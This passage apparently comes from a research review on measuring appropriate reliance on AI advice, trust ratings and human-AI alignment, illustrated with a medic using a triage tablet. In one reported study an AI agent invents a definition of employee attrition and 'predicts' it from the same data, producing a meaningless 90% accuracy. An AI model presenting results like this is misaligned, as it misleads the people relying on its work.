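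### Two users who accept equally often

Suppose an AI gives advice on 100 cases with two possible answers each, and it is right on 80. Two users each accept 80 recommendations and reject 20. The first accepts 64 right recommendations and 16 wrong ones, while the second accepts 76 right ones and 4 wrong ones. With two options, rejecting wrong advice means giving the right answer, so the first user gets another 4 cases right and the second another 16. Working with the AI, the first user is right on 68% of cases and the second on 92%.

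An acceptance rate of 80% is compatible with even more than this. By Schoeffer and colleagues' formulas, accuracy in this situation can be anything from 60% to 100%. Their expected figure for someone who cannot tell right advice from wrong is:

accuracy = A × p + (1 − A) × (1 − p)

Here A is the share of advice the person accepts and p is the share that is right. When both are 0.8, the result is 0.68, the same as the first user's score. She would have scored the same on average by choosing the 20 recommendations to reject at random, and would have scored 0.8 by accepting all of them.

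The formulas also show when a simple count of accepted recommendations is useful. Anyone who accepts fewer than 60 of the 100 recommendations will do worse than the AI alone, however well they choose which to accept. The more accurate the AI is, the less the user's skill at choosing can affect the result. If the AI is right 98% of the time and the user accepts 98% of its advice, accuracy must lie between 96% and 100%, so the acceptance rate alone is quite informative.

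With weaker systems, counting acceptances or looking only at accuracy can mislead designers. Schoeffer and colleagues imagine two kinds of explanation for an AI that is right 70% of the time, both of which raise users' accuracy from 50% to 60%. The first lowers acceptance from 50% to 30%, and users accept only correct recommendations. The second raises acceptance to 90%, but the recommendations users still reject are all correct. A designer who looked only at accuracy would rate the two equally, although the second makes users worse at spotting errors.

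### Rates that depend on who was right

The obvious remedy is to count right and wrong advice separately:

overreliance rate = wrong recommendations accepted / all wrong recommendations

underreliance rate = right recommendations rejected / all right recommendations

The first user has an overreliance rate of 80% and an underreliance rate of 20%. The second user's rates are 20% and 5%. Researchers can calculate both rates without knowing anyone's first answer, but Schemmer and colleagues object that people who accept advice may simply have already held the same opinion. They also think it matters ethically whether an AI's advice led someone to abandon a correct diagnosis or merely matched a mistake the person would have made alone.

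They therefore leave out every case in which the first answer and the advice agree, and calculate two ratios from the rest. Relative AI reliance (RAIR) covers the cases in which only the AI was right, and relative self-reliance (RSR) the cases in which only the person was:

RAIR = correct switches to the AI / cases in which only the AI was right

RSR = correct refusals to switch / cases in which only the person was right

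To calculate these for the two users, we need their first answers. We assume that both would have answered the same 76 cases correctly on their own, and that neither changes an answer when the AI agrees with it.

| Who was right at first | Cases | First user right in the end | Second user right in the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person and AI | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Only the AI | 20 | 4 | 16 |
| Only the person | 16 | 4 | 16 |
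| Neither | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 100 | 68 | 92 |

The first user has a RAIR of 20% and an RSR of 25%, compared with 80% and 100% for the second, although both switched in 16 of their 36 disagreements with the AI. The table also shows that the advice made the first user less accurate, since she would have got 76 right without it. The second user's overreliance rate is 20%, but all four of the wrong recommendations she accepted matched her own first answers, so the AI didn't change her answer in any of those cases.

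In the hotel experiment, explanations raised RAIR from 30% to 39% and left RSR about the same (72% without them, 69% with). Schemmer and colleagues conclude that explanations reduced underreliance without making people follow the AI blindly. That may be right, but the rise in RAIR only just reached statistical significance (p = .05).

Other experiments show why researchers should report both ratios. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), people who saw explanations containing examples had a higher RAIR than people who saw which features had influenced the AI. They also had a lower RSR than people who saw no explanation, meaning they gave up correct answers for wrong advice more often. Both differences were very uncertain, with intervals from about 1% or less to 25% or more. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding explanations raised overall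 appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But people overrode wrong advice in 40.0% of cases without explanations and 37.7% with them. The gain came from accepting right advice more often, so it isn't evidence that the explanations helped people spot errors.

Schemmer and colleagues' ratios also exclude every case in which the medic and the tablet make the same mistake. In these cases, the tablet's agreement may stop her from taking a second look, and the ratios cannot detect that harm. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) cites earlier evidence that people examine an AI's reasoning less closely when they agree with its conclusion.

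### Three views of appropriate reliance

Raees and Papangelis found that researchers have not settled on one definition of appropriate reliance. They searched for studies published since 2018, screened 729 results and kept the 22 that measured appropriate reliance through behaviour. Ten took what they call the traditional view, which compares the advice with the final decision and ignores the person's first answer. Ten took the appropriateness view, which is Schemmer and colleagues' approach. Two took the dominance view of Cabitza and colleagues, which is about whether the AI's influence on a person does good or harm.

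The terminology can be confusing because the same behavior has different names in different views. Suppose the medic answers "later", the tablet correctly shows "now", and she switches. This is appropriate reliance in the traditional view, correct AI reliance in the appropriateness view, and "beneficial over-reliance" in the dominance view. If she and the tablet are both wrong and she keeps her answer, she has over-relied according to the traditional view, but the appropriateness view excludes the case.

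Papers can use the same name for different calculations. Raees and Papangelis define the overreliance rate as the number of correct first answers that people changed to wrong ones because of the AI, divided by all initial disagreements. By that definition, the first user's rate is 12 out of 36, or 33%, whereas dividing the wrong recommendations she accepted by all wrong recommendations gave 80%. A reader who finds 33% in one paper and 80% in another could conclude that the people in the second were much more gullible, when they might have behaved identically.

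### Telling good advice from bad

A medic might accept wrong advice because she can't recognise it or because she accepts nearly everything. Signal detection theory, which psychologists also use to study how people read medical scans, provides a separate number for each. Let H be the share of right recommendations that she accepts and F the share of wrong ones. The function z converts a proportion into a position on a bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 80% becomes 0.84 and 20% becomes −0.84. Then:

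sensitivity d′ = z(H) − z(F)

criterion c = −(z(H) + z(F)) / 2

Sensitivity (d′) measures how well a user can tell right advice from wrong, and 0 means the user can't tell them apart. The criterion (c) measures the user's general readiness to accept advice, and a negative value means the user leans towards accepting it. The first user accepts 80% of both right and wrong advice, so her d′ is 0 and her c is −0.84. The second accepts 95% of right advice and 20% of wrong advice, which gives a d′ of 2.49 and a c of −0.40.

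Problems with c and d′ may need different remedies. Warning the medic that the tablet makes mistakes would probably make her more reluctant to accept any of its advice, which moves c. Teaching her that it is often wrong about blocked airways should raise d′. If a training course changes only c, it has made her more cautious but no better at telling good advice from bad.

The method assumes bell-shaped distributions, and it fails when someone accepts all or none of the wrong advice, which happens often if the AI makes only two or three errors. It can also overstate how well people judge advice if researchers include cases in which the person and the AI agreed from the start. Across all 100 cases, the first user seems to perform at chance. In the 36 disagreements, though, she accepted 4 of 20 right recommendations and 12 of 16 wrong ones, which gives a d′ of −1.5, worse than chance.

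### Judging the decision rather than the outcome

All these measures judge a decision by how it turned out, which can be unfair. If the tablet is right about 90% of bleeding cases and the medic has no other information, she should follow it every time, but she will still seem to have over-relied about one time in ten. In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) instead compare each person with an ideal decision-maker who sees the same case, the person's first answer and the AI's recommendation, and always picks the answer that is more likely to turn out well.

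Their method needs four scores. For the two users, with one point for each correct answer, these are:

1. The baseline is the better of the person alone and the AI alone. The person scores 76 and the AI 80, so it is 80.
2. The benchmark is the ideal decision-maker's score. If the available information always revealed who was right, it would be 96, because in four cases nobody was.
3. The constrained benchmark is the best possible score for someone who sides with the AI as often as the user did. Both users sided with it in 16 of 36 disagreements. Had all 16 been cases in which the AI was right, the score would have been 92.
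4. The last is the user's actual score, 68 or 92.

The distance from the baseline to the benchmark, here 16 points, is the most that anyone could gain by choosing well between the two answers. Guo and colleagues express two kinds of loss as shares of it:

reliance loss = (benchmark − constrained benchmark) / (benchmark − baseline)

discrimination loss = (constrained benchmark − actual score) / (benchmark − baseline)

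Both users have a reliance loss of 4/16, or 25%, because they sided with the AI a little too rarely. The second user has no discrimination loss, but the first has one of 24/16, or 150%, so she lost more by picking the wrong cases than she could have gained in total from working with the AI.

The benchmark of 96 is unrealistically high, since no medic can always tell who is right. Guo and colleagues use this sort of calculation as an upper bound. They get a lower benchmark by grouping similar cases and finding the best choice for each group.

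Guo and colleagues then reanalysed three earlier experiments. In one, Bansal and colleagues had given people AI help with multiple-choice questions from the law school admission test. They had found that explanations did not improve results, and suspected that the explanations made people rely on the AI too much. Guo and colleagues agree that people relied on it too much, but found that this lowered their performance very little. Nearly all of the loss came from misjudging when to accept the AI's answer, so persuading people to trust the AI less in general would hardly have helped.

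In another of the experiments, Fogliato and colleagues had people predict whether defendants would be arrested again. Some answered both before and after seeing the AI's prediction, while others saw it straight away. There was no clear difference in accuracy between the two groups. In the reanalysis, answering first brought people closer to the right amount of reliance but made them slightly worse at choosing when to rely on the AI. The judge-advisor procedure may therefore change the behaviour that researchers use it to measure.

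This method is attractive for medicine partly because its score can count some errors more than others. A researcher can penalize undertriage ten times as heavily as overtriage, so that rejecting a correct "now" lowers the score far more than rejecting a correct "later". However, the method requires a first answer and only allows a choice between that answer and the AI's, so it does not suit a medic who settles on 1,000 ml as a compromise.

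### Physicians and a worthless classification

Most of this evidence comes from people without relevant expertise, so it may not show whether professionals are much better at noticing bad advice. Twenty of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed used novices, mainly online crowd workers, and seven simulated the AI.

Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, tested this with 223 physicians in two experiments. Each physician saw 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI had supposedly classified half the patients as having high sensitivity to a new drug and half as having low sensitivity. The physician decided whether to treat each patient and immediately learned whether the patient recovered. The classifications were actually meaningless. In the first experiment, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it in both groups.

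The 105 physicians in that experiment treated 89% of the "high sensitivity" patients and 56% of the "low sensitivity" patients. The two groups responded identically, so there was no medical reason for the difference, and Vinas and colleagues could use it to measure reliance on the AI without asking for a first answer. Going by the averages, each physician gave the drug to about ten fewer patients in the "low sensitivity" group, and about five fewer patients per physician would have recovered as a result.

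The physicians had a fair chance to notice. On average, each treated about 17 "low sensitivity" patients, about 12 of whom would have recovered. Each left 13 untreated, and only about three of those would have recovered. Afterwards, the physicians rated the drug's effectiveness for these patients at 51 out of 100, close to the correct 50. But they mistakenly rated it at 69.5 for the patients the AI had recommended.

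In the second experiment, 70% of patients recovered with or without the drug, so it had no effect. The 118 physicians gave it to 78% of "high sensitivity" patients and 37% of the others. They rated its effectiveness at 68 for the first group and 47 for the second, when the correct rating for both was zero. Someone who treats most patients in a group where most would recover anyway sees many apparent successes. Following the AI also left fewer untreated patients for comparison.

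These results make it hard to assume that medical training protects people from bad AI advice, but they don't show how often doctors would be misled in a hospital. The participants were survey volunteers who said they were doctors. They had no patient histories to examine, and Vinas and colleagues did not tell them whether the AI had been validated. No group saw the same labels without any mention of AI. An earlier study by the same team found a similar pattern among laypeople who weren't told that the classification was AI-based, so any official-looking label might produce part of the effect. The physicians' ratings of the AI's reliability, collected only in the first experiment, did not predict whom they treated.

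### Eyes, brains and heartbeats

Some researchers also use sensors. An eye tracker records where people look and for how long, and usually their pupil size. Electroencephalography (EEG) records electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp, and other devices measure heart rate or sweating. Zhang, Ketenci Argın and colleagues (2024) used EEG in a laboratory experiment, reported in *Measuring the effect of mental workload and explanations on appropriate AI reliance*. Unlike questionnaires, sensors don't require the medic to stop working.

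None of these devices records trust. The medic may keep looking at a recommendation because she depends on it or because she thinks it is wrong. Her pupils widen when she concentrates, is frightened or is in fading light. Before treating such a signal as a measure of trust, researchers would have to show that it changes when they alter people's trust but not their workload, for example by giving two groups different information about the AI's accuracy, and that it stays the same when they alter only the workload. They would then have to repeat both tests with new people and a new task.

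### What reliance measures need

Researchers need to know which advice was wrong to calculate an overreliance rate. They can't calculate one for triage dilemmas in which every option is defensible, and *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* points out that personal and moral advice may also have no single right answer. In such dilemmas, researchers can still record whether a medic changed their decision after seeing the AI's advice, but they can't tell whether the change was a mistake.

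Reliance is also harder to measure when the answers are more complicated. With three or more triage categories, the medic can rightly reject the tablet's recommendation and then choose another wrong category. Raees and Papangelis add that most of the measures assume that a person either accepts or rejects one piece of advice, which does not fit generative AI output. A written treatment plan might be excellent apart from one dangerous dose, and a medic who corrects the dose has neither accepted nor rejected the plan.

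The other requirement is that the AI make enough errors. Suppose again that a tablet is wrong about one casualty in fifty, and that the medic would have been right on her own about four-fifths of those. A researcher would need about 1,250 casualties, or more than sixty exercises with twenty casualties each, to observe 20 cases in which the tablet was wrong and the medic would have been right.

Experimenters usually get around this by choosing cases where the AI fails. Schemmer and colleagues' AI was 86% accurate, but they selected the reviews so that half of its advice was wrong. Otherwise, each participant would have seen only two or three errors. Even then, each person's RAIR and RSR were probably each based on about four cases, since people were right a little over half the time on their own.

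The selection also makes the results harder to interpret. On these reviews the AI was no better than chance, so people who largely ignored it lost nothing on average. Schemmer and colleagues nevertheless describe the RAIR of 30% in the group without explanations as severe underreliance. Participants received no feedback after the two practice reviews and may not have realised how bad the advice was. A medic in a long exercise with feedback would realise and soon become suspicious of the tablet. Her behaviour would then show how she treats an adviser that is wrong half the time, and she may treat one that is wrong once in fifty casualties quite differently.

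## How well trust ratings predict what people do

Measuring reliance properly requires a demanding experiment, while collecting a trust rating takes a minute. If medics who give a tablet higher ratings also follow its advice more often, a hospital could use ratings instead of running the experiment.

### Do people who trust more rely more?

Patton (2023), in *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use*, gathered 25 published correlations from ten papers between people's trust ratings and how much they used automation or agreed with it. The average was .15, and eight were negative, meaning that people who trusted the automation more relied on it less. Patton and Wickens (2024), in *The relationship of trust and dependence*, also describe the average correlation across people as "quite low".

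An invented example shows what .15 means for one person. Suppose medics accept 70% of a tablet's recommendations on average, and about two thirds of them accept between 55% and 85%. Without a trust rating, the best guess for any medic is 70%. If her rating is one standard deviation above average, which puts her above about five sixths of her colleagues, the best guess rises to 72%, and the two-thirds range becomes 57% to 87%. If a researcher picks two medics at random, the one with the higher rating will also be the one who relies more about 55% of the time, when a coin toss would be right 50% of the time. (These figures assume that both measures follow a bell curve.)

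The true link could be somewhat stronger, because noise in either measure lowers a correlation. If the trust ratings had a reliability of .9 and the reliance measures only .5, a correlation of .15 would correspond to .22 without the noise, and the 55% would rise to 57%. But one of the papers gave the figure for a significant correlation and omitted the figure for a non-significant one, which probably raised the average a little.

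The individual results ranged from −.23 to .71, but the extremes came from tiny groups. Muir and Moray found the .71 in one experiment with six people and −.16 in another with six. Even so, they reported that operators used the automation they trusted and rejected the automation they distrusted. These findings can both be true, because each operator may rely most on the machine she trusts most, even if the most trusting operator isn't the heaviest user.

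More recent military evidence is limited, but it also suggests that trust ratings predict behavior poorly. In *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks* (Ranes, Vogl and Atchley, 2025), 17 US Army aviators managed four simulated cockpit tasks at once and could hand any of them to automation. They filled in the Jian questionnaire after each of four five-minute trials. Their scores did not predict how long they left the automation on, whether they switched it on themselves, or whether they did so when prompted.

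Aviators' use of the automation depended heavily on the task. They handed over resource management in 59 of 68 trials but system monitoring in only 24. They also followed prompts more often when their workload was high. But they used the automation about as much when it was 70% reliable as when it was 90% reliable, so their behaviour was not a good measure of its quality either. A study of 17 people could easily miss a correlation of .15, so these results don't show that trust had no effect.

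### Averages agree better than individuals

Ratings look much more useful in *Adjust for Trust* (2025). Participants repeatedly rated their trust in an AI assistant. The researchers grouped interactions by the person's last rating and calculated how often people at each trust level switched to the AI's answer. The correlation between trust level and switching rate was between .80 and .95, depending on the task.

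This is consistent with Patton's .15, because averaging removes most of the variation between individual decisions. Suppose people accept 60% of recommendations after giving a trust rating of 1, 62.5% after a 2, and so on up to 75% after a 7. The correlation between the seven ratings and their average acceptance rates is 1. If all seven ratings are equally common, the correlation between a rating and a single decision to accept is only .11. A designer could correctly conclude that higher trust goes with more acceptance, but still couldn't say whether a medic who gives a rating of 7 will accept the next recommendation.

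In the same study, higher trust went with accepting more of the AI's wrong advice (overreliance, correlations of .50 to .78) and rejecting less of its right advice (underreliance, correlations of −.74 to −.90). We would expect this if trust makes people more willing to accept advice in general but no better at judging it. The analysis pooled all participants, so the pattern could come from differences between people, changes in each person's trust, or both.

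Researchers can also make a system more or less reliable and measure how trust ratings and reliance change. Patton and Wickens reviewed experiments of this kind and found that trust ratings rose twice as fast as reliance when automation became more reliable. A developer who makes a triage tablet more reliable may therefore see a large rise in its trust score but a much smaller change in how much medics rely on it.

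In *Effect of Teledermatologist Supervision in AI Skin Cancer Apps on Patients’ Trust*, a randomised trial, having a specialist supervise the AI's assessment raised both patients' trust ratings and their stated intention to follow the advice. Average trust was 77 with supervision and 66 when the AI worked alone, and supervision multiplied the odds of a stronger intention by about 1.7. The trial did not measure whether anybody followed the advice, and people don't always do what they intend.

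In a randomised study of internal medicine faculty, described in the news report *Doctors Trust AI Consultation Advice as Much as Human Advice, Study Finds* (2026), physicians rated AI-generated consultation advice as highly as advice from human specialists. They also adopted its recommendations at nearly the same rate whichever source they thought it came from. The study is useful evidence about how physicians treat AI advice, and a survey alone would have given the right impression. But it is weak evidence that ratings predict adoption, because neither measure differed much between the two sources. The averages would look the same if the physicians who gave low ratings had adopted the advice as often as those who gave high ones.

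### Advisers that are always wrong

A stronger test is to give people an adviser that clearly doesn't deserve their trust. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), Jones, Wong and colleagues asked students 30 two-choice questions about science, logic and probability. The students then discussed five of the questions with an AI by text message. In the first four conversations, the AI argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. The fifth was about a question the student had been unsure of, and the AI always argued against the student's answer.

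The 123 students in the first experiment learned the right answer after each conversation, but the 128 in the second did not. At the end, everyone rated from 1 to 7 how likely they would be to follow the adviser in a real situation and how often it had said something wrong.

| Feedback | AI's record in the first four conversations | Students persuaded in the fifth | Would follow it in a real situation | How often it was wrong |
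|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Always right | 95% | 4.1 | 3.0 |
| Yes | Half right | 80% | 3.9 | 4.6 |
| Yes | Always wrong | 61% | 2.5 | 5.6 |
| No | Always right | 90% | 4.5 | 3.0 |
| No | Half right | 88% | 3.9 | 4.0 |
| No | Always wrong | 89% | 3.9 | 4.0 |

When students received feedback, the always-wrong adviser came last in both ratings and behaviour. The group's average rating for following it was only 2.5, yet 61% of students still gave in to it after watching it fail four times in a row. Someone who saw only that rating would expect far fewer students to give in.

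Without feedback, the adviser's record made no difference to how many students it persuaded in the fifth conversation. But students said that the always-right adviser had been wrong less often than the other two. Their ratings for following it were also more favorable, although that difference could easily be due to chance. Jones and colleagues suggest that students may have been vaguely aware that an adviser was unreliable, but not enough to change their decisions.

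They also suggest that students may have based their ratings on how they had already behaved, and their data give this some support. When the AI disagreed with students in the first four conversations, the always-right adviser persuaded them 83% of the time and the always-wrong one 53%. The students felt sure about those questions, so they had a better chance of noticing bad arguments. A student who had resisted an adviser several times could reasonably say afterwards that it was often wrong. Her rating might then be a fair summary of the earlier conversations but a poor guide to what she would do on a question she knew little about.

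A third experiment randomly assigned 420 students to receive feedback or not. This time the fifth question was one they had answered correctly and with great confidence, so anyone who gave in was abandoning a right answer. Among students who had conversations and received feedback, 67% gave in to an adviser that had previously been right and 21% to one that had been wrong. Without feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, and the difference was not significant. Ratings for following the adviser also differed only with feedback. However, students' ratings of how deceptive the AI was depended on its record even without feedback, when their decisions did not differ significantly.

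The last experiment compared AI and human advisers. Participants were adults recruited online, and all of them received feedback. The AI persuaded 90% of people in the final conversation if it had always been right before, and 55% if it had been right half the time. For human advisers, the figures were 51% and 45%. The ratings again matched what people did. People said they would be more likely to follow the AI if it had a better record, but a better record had no such effect for human advisers.

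Overall, these results are fairly favourable to trust ratings. But participants gave their ratings after their last decision, so the experiments show that ratings can describe past behaviour but don't test whether they can predict future behaviour. The experiments also used single questions about reliability and error rather than a validated trust questionnaire.

### From following advice to making good decisions

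Even a rating that predicted reliance perfectly would not show whether people were right to rely on the system. Buçinca and colleagues (2020) found that two common ways of evaluating explainable AI did not predict how well people performed on actual decisions. One was the proxy task, in which people guess what the AI will answer instead of using it to make a decision, and the other was asking people how much they trusted or preferred the system. *The Value of Measuring Trust in AI* (Benk, Tolmeijer and colleagues, 2022) cites this as one of three studies in which behaviour did not match self-report. It also asks what a designer should do when one kind of explanation gets a higher average trust score than another. The higher score doesn't show that adopting that explanation would help anyone.

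*Beyond Confidence Scores* (Gurney, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a more recent experiment with 272 people, compared five ways of telling people how well an AI performs. Stating its overall accuracy, which the paper describes as the most common approach, did not improve decisions. Information about how the AI had done on similar past cases did, especially when the AI was confident but wrong. People who made better decisions did not report understanding the system better. Understanding is different from trust, so the experiment is only indirect evidence about trust ratings, but it shows that self-report can miss a real improvement in decisions.

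Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, asked about trust more directly. They gave 20 professionals an AI agent and half an hour to build a model that predicted which employees would leave a company. The data did not record who had left, so without guidance the agent invented a definition of leaving and then "predicted" it from the same information used in the definition. This produced a meaningless accuracy of about 90%. Eleven of the 20 submissions contained this kind of error. Participants who trusted the agent more were more confident and satisfied and found the work less demanding, but their work was no better.

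Ma and colleagues also compared what people said about delegating with what they did. Stated willingness to delegate was only weakly related to how involved people stayed in the task, while the amount they actually delegated was closely related to how much they finished and how well they understood it. This is a reason to be cautious about the DARPA and Dstl work on willingness to delegate. Because the study by Ma and colleagues had only 20 participants, they present their results as hypotheses for larger studies to test.

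Trust ratings are therefore weak evidence only for some purposes. A rating is direct evidence of a medic's attitude, though a flawed questionnaire can distort it. It is indirect evidence of whether she will follow the tablet's advice, because other things also affect her decision. It is weaker still as evidence that she will follow the advice at the right times, because that depends on how often the tablet is right and whether she can spot its errors.

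The earlier invented figures show how weakly trust ratings may be related to correct triage. A medic with above-average trust would accept about 2.3 more recommendations per hundred than the average medic. Suppose there are two triage categories and she can't tell good advice from bad. With the same trust rating, she could sort about 1.8 more casualties per hundred correctly than the average medic if the tablet is right 90% of the time, the same number if it is right half the time, and about 0.9 fewer if it is right only 30% of the time.

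### Why attitude and action separate

One reason is that people compare the system with themselves. In experiments on managing a warehouse and detecting hostile ships, Patton found that people used automation more when their trust in it was high relative to their confidence in their own ability. Suppose one medic rates her trust in the tablet at 5 and her confidence in her own triage at 6, while a new colleague rates the tablet at 4 and himself at 2. He will probably use the tablet more than she does, although their trust ratings alone would predict the opposite.

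Workload can also change behaviour without a matching change in trust. Patton describes an experiment by Karpinsky and colleagues in which people under greater workload trusted the automation less but also spent less time looking at the automated task, presumably because they had no attention to spare. A medic with ten casualties may likewise accept a recommendation she would rather have checked.

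Fatigue could have a similar effect. Patton cites a review by Hoff and Bashir that lists an operator's physical well-being among the things that can change reliance without changing trust. A doctor in the eleventh hour of a shift may accept advice that she would have questioned in the first, even though her opinion of the system is the same. Ratings and decisions collected from rested volunteers in a half-hour session would not show this.

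People sometimes rely on a system they doubt because they have nothing better. For *Do We Know What They Know We Know?*, Pal, Duddu and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight graduate students. The students used AI heavily despite doubting its accuracy, and avoided human teachers, whom they trusted, because they feared looking stupid. One said, "If I am stuck at 2 AM, AI is my only option". The students were describing their own habits, and eight people can't show how common the pattern is. But a medic far from a hospital may also rely on a tablet she doubts because she has no surgeon to ask.

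Fear of blame may also affect whether people follow an AI's advice, especially in medicine. If a doctor overrides an AI that turns out to be right, the record will show that she rejected correct advice, so following it may feel safer even when she thinks it is wrong. Pal and colleagues cite earlier research suggesting that people sometimes rely on AI partly to shift accountability for errors. But a doctor who expects to be blamed for the AI's mistakes might reject advice she believes, or order another test before acting on it. A hospital could therefore change how much its doctors rely on the system by changing its rules on responsibility, without altering the software or anyone's opinion of it.

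The final reason is that an overall rating covers everything the tablet does, but the medic decides whether to follow its advice for one casualty at a time. If she trusts it on bleeding and doubts it on airways, she may rate it 5 both in a week when she follows nearly all its advice and in a week when she rejects most of it, because the injuries are different.

Researchers can reduce this problem by asking people how much they trust each recommendation. In *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a pilot study mostly of nurses, participants read 21 fictional cases, accepted or rejected the AI's recommendation in each, and rated their trust every time. Each rating then concerns the same advice as the decision. But people may try to make the two answers consistent. Someone who has just accepted a recommendation might be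 reluctant to say she distrusts it, which would make ratings look better at predicting behaviour than they are.

### What ratings can still reveal

The best argument for trust ratings is that they may help a hospital predict whether staff will use a system at all before it buys one, when there is no behaviour to observe. Whether to use a system is a general decision, so a general attitude is a more suitable predictor of it than of reliance on the system for a single casualty. The skin cancer trial gives some support to this use, since people were more willing to follow advice from the version they trusted more. Ratings are probably most informative for this purpose when staff are free to ignore the system and the options differ a lot.

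Ratings can also reveal discomfort. Patton points out that someone who has to depend on a system they distrust may feel stressed and keep checking it, which takes attention away from other work. In two studies with a total of 41 participants, people who trusted automation more looked at it less (average correlation −.31). Two medics might accept the same recommendations and sort the same casualties correctly, but one might end up exhausted from double-checking everything. A trust rating might pick up this difference when acceptance rates would not.

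Finally, people may express doubts that they don't act on. In their fifth conversation, the students who received no feedback gave in to good and bad advisers equally often, but they still favored the always-right adviser when asked about errors. Such doubts may be especially valuable when people have little freedom to act on them. If a protocol requires medics to follow the tablet, they will accept nearly all of its advice whatever they think of it, and a low trust rating may be the only sign that they have noticed something wrong.

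## Measuring alignment between a person and an AI partner

Trust ratings are weak evidence of whether a medic will follow an AI's advice at the right times, so some researchers measure how well the medic and the AI match. They expect people to delegate difficult decisions to a system that decides as they would, and DARPA has tested this idea with military medics. However, researchers use "alignment" to mean at least four things, and a medic and an AI can be aligned in one sense without being aligned in the others.

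### Four ways to match

| What matches | How researchers measure it | What the measure can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions | Count how often the person and the AI choose the same option | Different reasons for the same choice |
| Reasons or values | Ask about the priorities behind the choices, or infer them from many choices | Disagreement about the facts |
| Picture of the task | Compare what each partner knows and expects | Disagreement about what is worth doing |
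| The person's feeling of being aligned | Use a questionnaire | Differences the person hasn't noticed |

Matching decisions are the easiest form of alignment to count, but agreement on past cases may not carry over to new ones. *A Scale For Value Alignment In Human-AI Interaction* (Hegemann, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical assistant that answers a lecturer's email. A student asks for a thesis extension after a family emergency, and the assistant refuses because the lecturer has refused such requests before. The lecturer would have made an exception this time, but the assistant followed the lecturer's past decisions without having the values behind them.

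Psychologists call a shared understanding of the task a shared mental model. The medic and the tablet might have the same priorities, but if the tablet's recommendations are based on two helicopters coming and she knows there is only one, they will soon disagree about whom to evacuate. In human teams, researchers often ask each member to rate how closely pairs of ideas are related, then compare the ratings. They can also pause a simulation and ask everyone what is happening and what will happen next. With an AI partner, they can compare the medic's answers with the information the software is using, or test whether she can predict its next recommendation. Hegemann and colleagues point out that a person and an AI can share an understanding of the task while the AI pursues outcomes the person would reject.

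### Same decision, different reasons

A triage decision combines a judgement about facts with a judgement about values. The medic estimates the probability p that a casualty needs urgent treatment. She also has a view on how many times worse it is to miss an urgent case than to treat someone too early, which we can call k. To keep the expected harm as low as possible, she should choose "now" when:

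p > 1 / (1 + k)

Suppose she considers a missed emergency nine times worse, so her threshold is 10%. The tablet's developers set k to 4, which gives a threshold of 20%. These are three invented casualties:

| Casualty | Medic's estimate | Tablet's estimate | Medic's choice | Tablet's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 15% | 30% | Now | Now |
| B | 15% | 15% | Now | Later |
| C | 5% | 30% | Later | Now |

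The medic and the tablet agree about casualty A even though their values and their estimates of how likely the casualty is to need urgent care both differ. They disagree about casualty B only because of their values, and the developers could fix that by changing the tablet's k. Matching the tablet's k to the medic's would not settle their disagreement about casualty C, because it comes from their different estimates. Resolving it requires finding out whose estimates are more accurate, which, unlike the choice of k, is a factual question.

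*High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models* (2026) applies this split to emergency triage by language models. The researchers asked each model for the probability that a patient needed emergency care and, in a separate query, for a recommendation. They asked for the recommendation in eight ways, one with no stated priorities and seven with a particular value of k expressed in plain language. They could therefore examine a model's factual estimates separately from how it weighs errors. Researchers could do the same with the medic to tell which kind of disagreement they were measuring.

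Reasons also matter to the person who receives the advice. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, published in November 2026, found that agreement on decisions and agreement on reasons have separate effects. A study that shows participants only an AI's choices therefore can't measure how they would respond to its reasoning. To separate the two effects, researchers would have to show participants the same choice, one they agree with, and give some of them reasoning like their own and others different reasoning.

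### In the Moment: profiling a medic

The largest test of alignment in high-stakes decisions is DARPA's In the Moment programme, announced in March 2022. It covers decisions that have no agreed right answer, even among experts. Its first phase was about triage in small military units, and its second expanded to cyber defence. DARPA's *Developing Trustworthy AI to Inform Decisions When Every Moment Counts* (2023) lists separate teams for profiling people, building the AI systems and running the evaluation, so the companies that build the systems do not grade them.

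The programme describes people by their "key decision-making attributes". DARPA's *HR0011SB20254-10 Predictive Architectures for Decision-Making (PPADM) Frequently Asked Questions* (2025) defines an attribute as something other than competence and expertise that shapes an expert's difficult decisions, such as their values or how much information they need before acting. There is no fixed list. The military study described below used four:

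- Merit focus is how far a medic prioritises patients according to their moral responsibility for the situation.
- Affiliation focus is how far she favours patients with closer ties to her own unit.
- Personal safety is how far she puts her own safety first when there is danger.
- Search or stay is how far she prefers looking for more casualties to treating the ones she has.

*Modeling Human Decision Attributes to Enhance AI Trustworthiness* (Cohn, Bixler and colleagues, 2025) describes how one of the programme's teams estimated attributes. The team wrote scenarios containing "probes", hard choices designed to bring out a single attribute. A probe might show two casualties and offer five courses of action. Some actions save the most lives, while others put scarce resources into the person with the worst injuries. Each answer gets a score on the attribute.

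One answer reveals little about a medic's priorities, since someone who usually tries to save the most lives may make an exception. Cohn and colleagues therefore describe each person with a distribution, which shows how often she scores high or low and how much her scores vary. They build it with kernel density estimation, which places a small hump over each score and adds the humps together. A medic whose scores are nearly all high gets one tall peak at the high end, while one who changes her priorities with the situation gets a wide, low curve.

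Getting enough answers is difficult. Preliminary analyses suggested that an accurate profile needs 30 to 50 probes per person per scenario, but one experiment used about 12 per attribute and the next used only six per scenario. Smoothing six answers into a curve makes a profile look more precise than the data justify.

Some evidence suggests that the profiles capture more than a person's answers to a written test. In *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*, McVay, de Visser and colleagues report that attribute scores predicted behaviour in a freer virtual-reality exercise, including the order in which people treated casualties and whom they evacuated.

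### Setting an AI to match

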